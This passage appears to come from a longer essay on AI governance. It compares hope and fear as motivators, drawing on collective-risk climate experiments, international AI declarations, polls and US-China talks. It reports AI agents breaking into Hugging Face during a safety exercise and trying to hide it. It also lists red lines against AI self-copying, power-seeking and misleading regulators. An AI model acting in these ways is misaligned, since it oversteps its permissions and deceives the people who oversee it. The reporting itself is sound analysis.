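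The argument about open choices is still good, but it supports preventing every irreversible mistake, not just extinction. Forethought thinks some group is at least as likely to lock in its values or institutions this century as humanity is to go extinct. It recommends treaties that expire unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and sharing power over advanced AI so that no country or company dominates. People with different ideals could support all of these if they expect to do better in an open contest than under whoever would otherwise win.

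MacAskill's own aim, which he calls "viatopia", is close to Ord's. It is a society that can guide itself towards the best futures. Existential risk would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He prefers this to planning an ideal society because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. Viatopia is much less specific than a utopia, but it is still a positive goal that some people would reject. Someone who thinks that false religions lead people to hell, for example, won't want many moral outlooks to flourish.

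### What to tell a powerful AI

Some researchers argue that engineers can't build a very powerful AI that is merely not a catastrophe. An asteroid is harmless once it has missed the Earth, but an AI continues to act and needs something to aim for. If its goals leave out something people value, such as conscious experience, the AI may get rid of it whenever that helps achieve those goals. Its makers therefore have to decide what counts as human or sentient and what the AI should preserve. On this view, experts talk about doom partly because nearly everyone opposes it, so engineers can concentrate on it without arguing about politics.

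Even if the makers ask the AI to work out what is right, someone still has to decide what it should do when a principle leads to a conclusion that seems unacceptable. Moral philosophers often revise the principle in such cases. Those who make this argument compare the task to writing a constitution, which sets a framework and leaves most decisions to later generations. They don't want a few engineers to plan the future in detail.

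Critics reply that aiming at a mistaken ideal is more dangerous. A company might become convinced that it had found the right goals, give them to a powerful AI, and discover its mistake too late to correct it. The critics would reject a design with a real chance of such an error even if its expected results looked better than those of a cautious design. The first argument shows that makers can't avoid choosing some goals, and the critics give a good reason to choose goals that people can change.

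An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is appealing because such an AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human values, but its makers would still have to decide who may correct it. The proposal to build AI on negative rights has a similar limit. A list of things an AI must never do would narrow its choices, but the AI would still need a purpose to choose between the remaining plans.

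Governments could avoid the problem by banning anyone from building such an AI, because they would then not have to agree on its goals. A transhumanist would probably consider a permanent ban a catastrophe, but might accept a temporary one, if only because a badly designed AI could kill him before he reached the future he wants.

### Whether hope or fear makes people act

People who agree on what to prevent may still do nothing about it. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) tested whether imagining an ideal society makes people more willing to act. In one experiment, 201 Americans either wrote about their ideal society first or went straight to a questionnaire about how much they wanted to help change society, for example by donating money, volunteering or talking to friends and family. Those who had imagined an ideal society averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale,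 against 4.34 for the others. They were also less satisfied with the society they lived in.

A further experiment, on 197 Americans, suggests that the order matters. People who described an ideal society, either on its own or before describing their present one, became more willing to act. People who described the present first and the ideal second did not differ from those who hadn't imagined an ideal. Jungk's future workshops also put criticism before fantasy, but they then go on to practical steps, which may restore people's motivation.

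The kind of ideal probably matters too. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues compared a Green utopia with a science-fiction one because they expected a utopia's content to affect motivation. Kashima and Fernando warn that utopian thinking can also make some people withdraw further from society.

These experiments did not test imagining a terrible society. Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, compared good and bad futures in two experiments on climate change, with 413 and 440 Americans. Participants chose pictures and wrote for at least three minutes about a future in which people had dealt with climate change or had failed to. They then rated their intentions to protest, vote, sign petitions, save energy and so on. These are the averages on a seven-point scale:

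| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| Imagine a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| Think about the climate today | – | 3.93 |
| No task | 3.63 | 3.35 |

Imagining a good future had the clearer effect in the first experiment, and imagining a bad one did in the second. The other differences between people who imagined a future and people who did no task could be due to chance. In the second experiment, thinking about the present worked about as well as imagining a disaster, so the effect may not depend on picturing the future.

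Daysh and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because hope and fear partly cancel out. People who felt more hope intended to do more, and so did people who felt more fear. But imagining a bad future reduced hope in both experiments, and imagining a good one reduced fear in the second. Fear was more strongly linked to intentions, which is some evidence that a movement can motivate people without a positive vision. However, the researchers excluded anyone who didn't believe in man-made climate change, and they measured intentions rather than actions.

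The results may not carry over to AI. Someone who hopes for clean cities and someone who fears floods can sign the same climate petition. With AI, a mother who hopes for a cure for her daughter may want faster development, while a neighbour who fears extinction wants it to slow down. Imagining the future could make both more active without bringing them closer to agreement. An experiment on AI should therefore measure which actions people choose as well as how willing they are to act. After the writing task, researchers could give each participant $5 to keep, donate to medical AI research, or donate to a campaign for a pause in AI development.

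## What agreements on avoidance have required in practice

People who fear the same disaster can still fail to prevent it. They also have to agree on how likely it is, where the danger begins and who should give up what. Researchers have studied how well groups manage this in laboratory games modelled on climate change. Players stand to lose their own money, so nobody disputes that the disaster would be bad.

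### A loss that nobody wants

For *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the German biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each €40. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they hadn't paid in, and the fund bought a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it fell short, they risked losing everything they had left. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

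The expected savings in this table follow from the rules, assuming that a successful group splits the cost equally.

| Risk of loss if the group fails | Expected savings if it succeeds | Expected savings if nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

With a 10 per cent risk, players did better on average by paying nothing, so it is understandable that those groups missed the target. They disliked losing money as much as anyone else, but prevention cost half of what they had. A 10 per cent chance of losing €40 means an average loss of €4, so prevention would have been worth paying for if it had cost €2 each.

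Half of the groups still missed the target when failure carried a 90 per cent risk of losing their savings. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, groups often missed it narrowly. This is the worst way to fail, since players lose their contributions and probably their savings too.

Milinski's players knew the odds, but published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from well under 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent. Two governments that fear extinction equally could therefore still disagree about whether a treaty is worth the sacrifices it requires.

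### Where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know how much prevention is enough. Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Players first proposed a target and made non-binding pledges to contribute.

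Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. Others faced a loss of anywhere from €10 to €20, a threshold of anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both. Groups that knew the threshold mostly avoided disaster, even when they didn't know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds the same pattern across several experiments.

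Contributions fall when the threshold is uncertain because each player can then gain by holding back. Suppose everyone is giving 15 chips and the threshold is exactly 150. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves €1 but triggers the €15 loss, so she contributes it. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, her chip lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her, plus the 5-cent payment, so she gains 80 cents by keeping the chip. The other nine players lose 20 cents each, which leaves the group €1 worse off, but every player has the same incentive to hold back.

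Groups can cooperate without knowing the threshold exactly. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail above it. Their results strongly supported this. With the payoffs of the earlier experiment, that level is a range about 16 chips wide, where a €1 chip is worth roughly what it costs ($15/16 + 0.05 \approx 0.99$). Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 might therefore change very little, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 could turn failure into success.

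*Threshold uncertainty* cites evidence that players contribute more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when the damage grows with each missing contribution.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its makers lose control of it, and some researchers doubt that such a point exists. Governments could choose a limit themselves, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a system. But a chosen limit gives a government a reason to stop only if exceeding it has consequences, such as losing access to other countries' chips.

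### Who pays

Equal payments are an obvious way to share the cost when everyone has the same amount of money. *Resource heterogeneity* also reports a version of Milinski's game in which the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60. The total was the same as before, but paying €20 each would have taken everything from the poorest player and a third from the richest. Poorer players paid more than their share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the poor contributed disproportionately.

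Restricting AI would also burden countries unequally, but in a different way. A country without advanced AI companies would lose little today from a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, though it might give up future medicines. The United States would have to stop some of its most valuable companies from doing what investors fund them to do. China would lose its chance to catch up, and might see a freeze as a way to keep it in second place.

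In some ways, cooperation is easier in the games than it would be with AI. Players' contributions add up, so generous players can make up for a selfish one, but a single reckless developer could endanger everyone however careful the others were. Players also couldn't win by causing the disaster, whereas a company may think it will control a superintelligence and profit from it.

However, Milinski's students couldn't talk to or punish one another, and governments can do both. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Committed free riders didn't change, but the other players were less likely to give up when the group fell behind.

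Governments have sometimes settled all this in a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by requiring countries to limit named chemicals by fixed dates. It gave poorer countries ten extra years, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 had a fund to help poorer members pay. Governments could agree to this without knowing exactly how much damage the ozone layer could take. Companies could develop substitutes for most of the chemicals, but a father who hopes that superintelligence will cure his daughter may not accept a weaker AI as a substitute.

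### Texts about what to prevent

International texts on AI are much less precise. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories, which included the United States, China, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. No government at the summit publicly refused to sign, but the British had chosen whom to invite, and Russia wasn't there. The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop their own policies. The declaration isn't binding and sets no limit on any system.

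Scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed five red lines for AI systems:

- copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increasing their own power and influence;
- substantially helping people to build weapons of mass destruction;
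- carrying out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious harm;
- misleading their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other lines.

An engineer could test whether an AI copies itself, but governments would have to define "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" before an inspector could enforce the rest of the list. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for red lines that countries could verify. The statements aren't binding, and the signatories speak only for themselves, so a Chinese signatory doesn't commit the Chinese government.

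The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, was an attempt to turn such proposals into government policy. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and enforce them. The organisers suggested examples, such as bans on mass surveillance and on AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it postponed the hardest question, which was what to prohibit.

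That same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Trump hasn't moved since. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he thinks would destroy the technology's potential. (His administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.)

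The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further than the others by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Bengio, Yao, Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Few of these people would agree on what a good society looks like, so the list is decent evidence that people can support the same ban for different reasons.

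No country has signed the statement, so it isn't evidence that governments would agree to the ban. The heads of the leading AI companies, whose businesses the ban would affect most, didn't sign either. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support, so Bannon and Rice could easily disagree about whether the conditions had been met.

### Texts about what to aim for

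The positive text with the widest support is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which the organisation's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Its aims include human dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity, and peaceful and just societies, and it covers policy areas from education to health. Members report on their progress but face no penalty for ignoring the Recommendation. The United States wasn't a member then. It rejoined in 2023, but in 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of 2026, objecting to what it saw as UNESCO's ideological agenda.

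In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It called for AI to be open, ethical and safe, and to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance thought governments already worried too much about AI's dangers, and warned at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government thought the declaration paid too little attention to those dangers. It complained that the text didn't do enough on national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance.

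Both countries, along with China, endorsed the declaration from India's summit a year later. In all, 88 countries and international organisations supported its aims of spreading the benefits of AI and making it trustworthy, but everything in it is voluntary. Kratsios told the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, so American support for the declaration evidently didn't mean support for international rules.

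The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to every member state. The General Assembly had created it by consensus in 2025, limited it to non-military uses of AI, and asked the co-chairs to summarise the discussion rather than negotiate a treaty. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel that was to advise the dialogue by vote rather than by consensus, with 117 in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, as a spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

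### What polls on a ban asked

Polls suggest that many people would accept stricter limits than their governments have agreed to. In an autumn 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the British campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent supported a law against developing "smarter-than-human" AI.

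The two figures are similar but measure different things. An American who would allow superhuman AI after a convincing safety test counts towards the 64 per cent, while a Briton with the same opinion might well have opposed a ban. Both polls were for organisations that campaign for limits on AI, and polls in two rich English-speaking countries can't show whether people in other cultures share this support.

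The headline figures also don't show how much people would give up for a ban on superintelligence. A useful cross-national poll would use the same wording in every country but randomly vary which drawbacks respondents hear about. Some could hear only that a ban would prevent a possible catastrophe, others that it would also delay new medicines by ten years, and others that rival countries might not comply. Americans in the Cold War supported a mutual nuclear freeze but not a unilateral one, so support for a ban may also depend on what people expect China to do.

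### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, have begun to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it in September 2026 during trade consultations in the United States, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents.

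The two governments worded the agreement slightly differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising a further exchange "by November 2026" about "SI", and the Chinese government "in November 2026" about "AI". This difference is minor, but the threshold for a warning could cause real trouble. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

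Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, expects the U.S. and China to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack by an AI that accidentally shuts down a hospital. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Officials who report only serious harm might not report that incident, though it could be a better warning of losing control than many more damaging accidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, neither side had announced who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

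Bessent wanted the November exchange to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and keeps people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control.

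The promised exchange was separate from the leaders' meeting. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, still describes the exchange as due that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place.

After the summit, Bessent reported its most specific result, an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments haven't explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check. Without those details,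 an officer who approves an AI's recommendation after two seconds might satisfy the rule.

In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was narrow but clear, because the term "nuclear weapon" is well understood.

Neither country has given up much so far. An incident channel requires little of either government, and few generals want a machine to start a war by itself. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said the military agreement wouldn't affect the race for AI supremacy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Abiri suggests that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release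 a system. Such requirements would test the governments' shared fear better, because they could delay products that companies in both countries want to sell.

### Which texts drew more support

| Text | Who supported it | Main refusals | Most specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Avoidance** | | | |
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None at the summit | Shared study of risks |
| AI safety dialogues, from 2023 | Individual scientists | Governments weren't asked to sign | Five red lines |
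| Red Lines call, 2025 | Over 200 prominent people | US rejects centralised control | Deadline of end of 2026 |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Over 100,000 people | Heads of leading AI companies | Conditional ban |
| **Positive goals** | | | |
| UNESCO, 2021 | 193 countries | US not a member | Detailed policy advice |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | US and Britain | Broad principles |
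| India, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | US endorsed it but rejects global governance | Voluntary initiatives |
| UN dialogue, 2026 | Open to all UN members | US opposed its scientific panel | Summary of discussion |

Positive texts have drawn wider support from governments, but all of UNESCO's members could vote on its text, while Britain invited fewer than 30 countries to Bletchley. The difference in support therefore doesn't show that governments agree more about ideals than about dangers. Britain's choices are slightly better evidence. It signed the Bletchley text but refused to sign the Paris one, partly because the Paris text neglected security. The United States also signed the first and refused the second, but it had changed presidents in between, and the Trump administration later endorsed India's positive text.

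Support for avoiding dangers was no firmer than support for ideals, since none of these texts is legally binding. On both, governments have mostly signed texts that require little of them, and the demanding proposals have come from people who don't have to carry them out. An agreement to avoid a danger can be firm where an institution has the power to enforce it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, and companies that break these bans can be fined up to 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

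Prohibitions seem easier to make specific than aspirations. UNESCO's recommendation on AI lists many aspirations, but one of its clearest passages calls on governments and companies not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China supported the recommendation but still uses AI for mass surveillance of its citizens.
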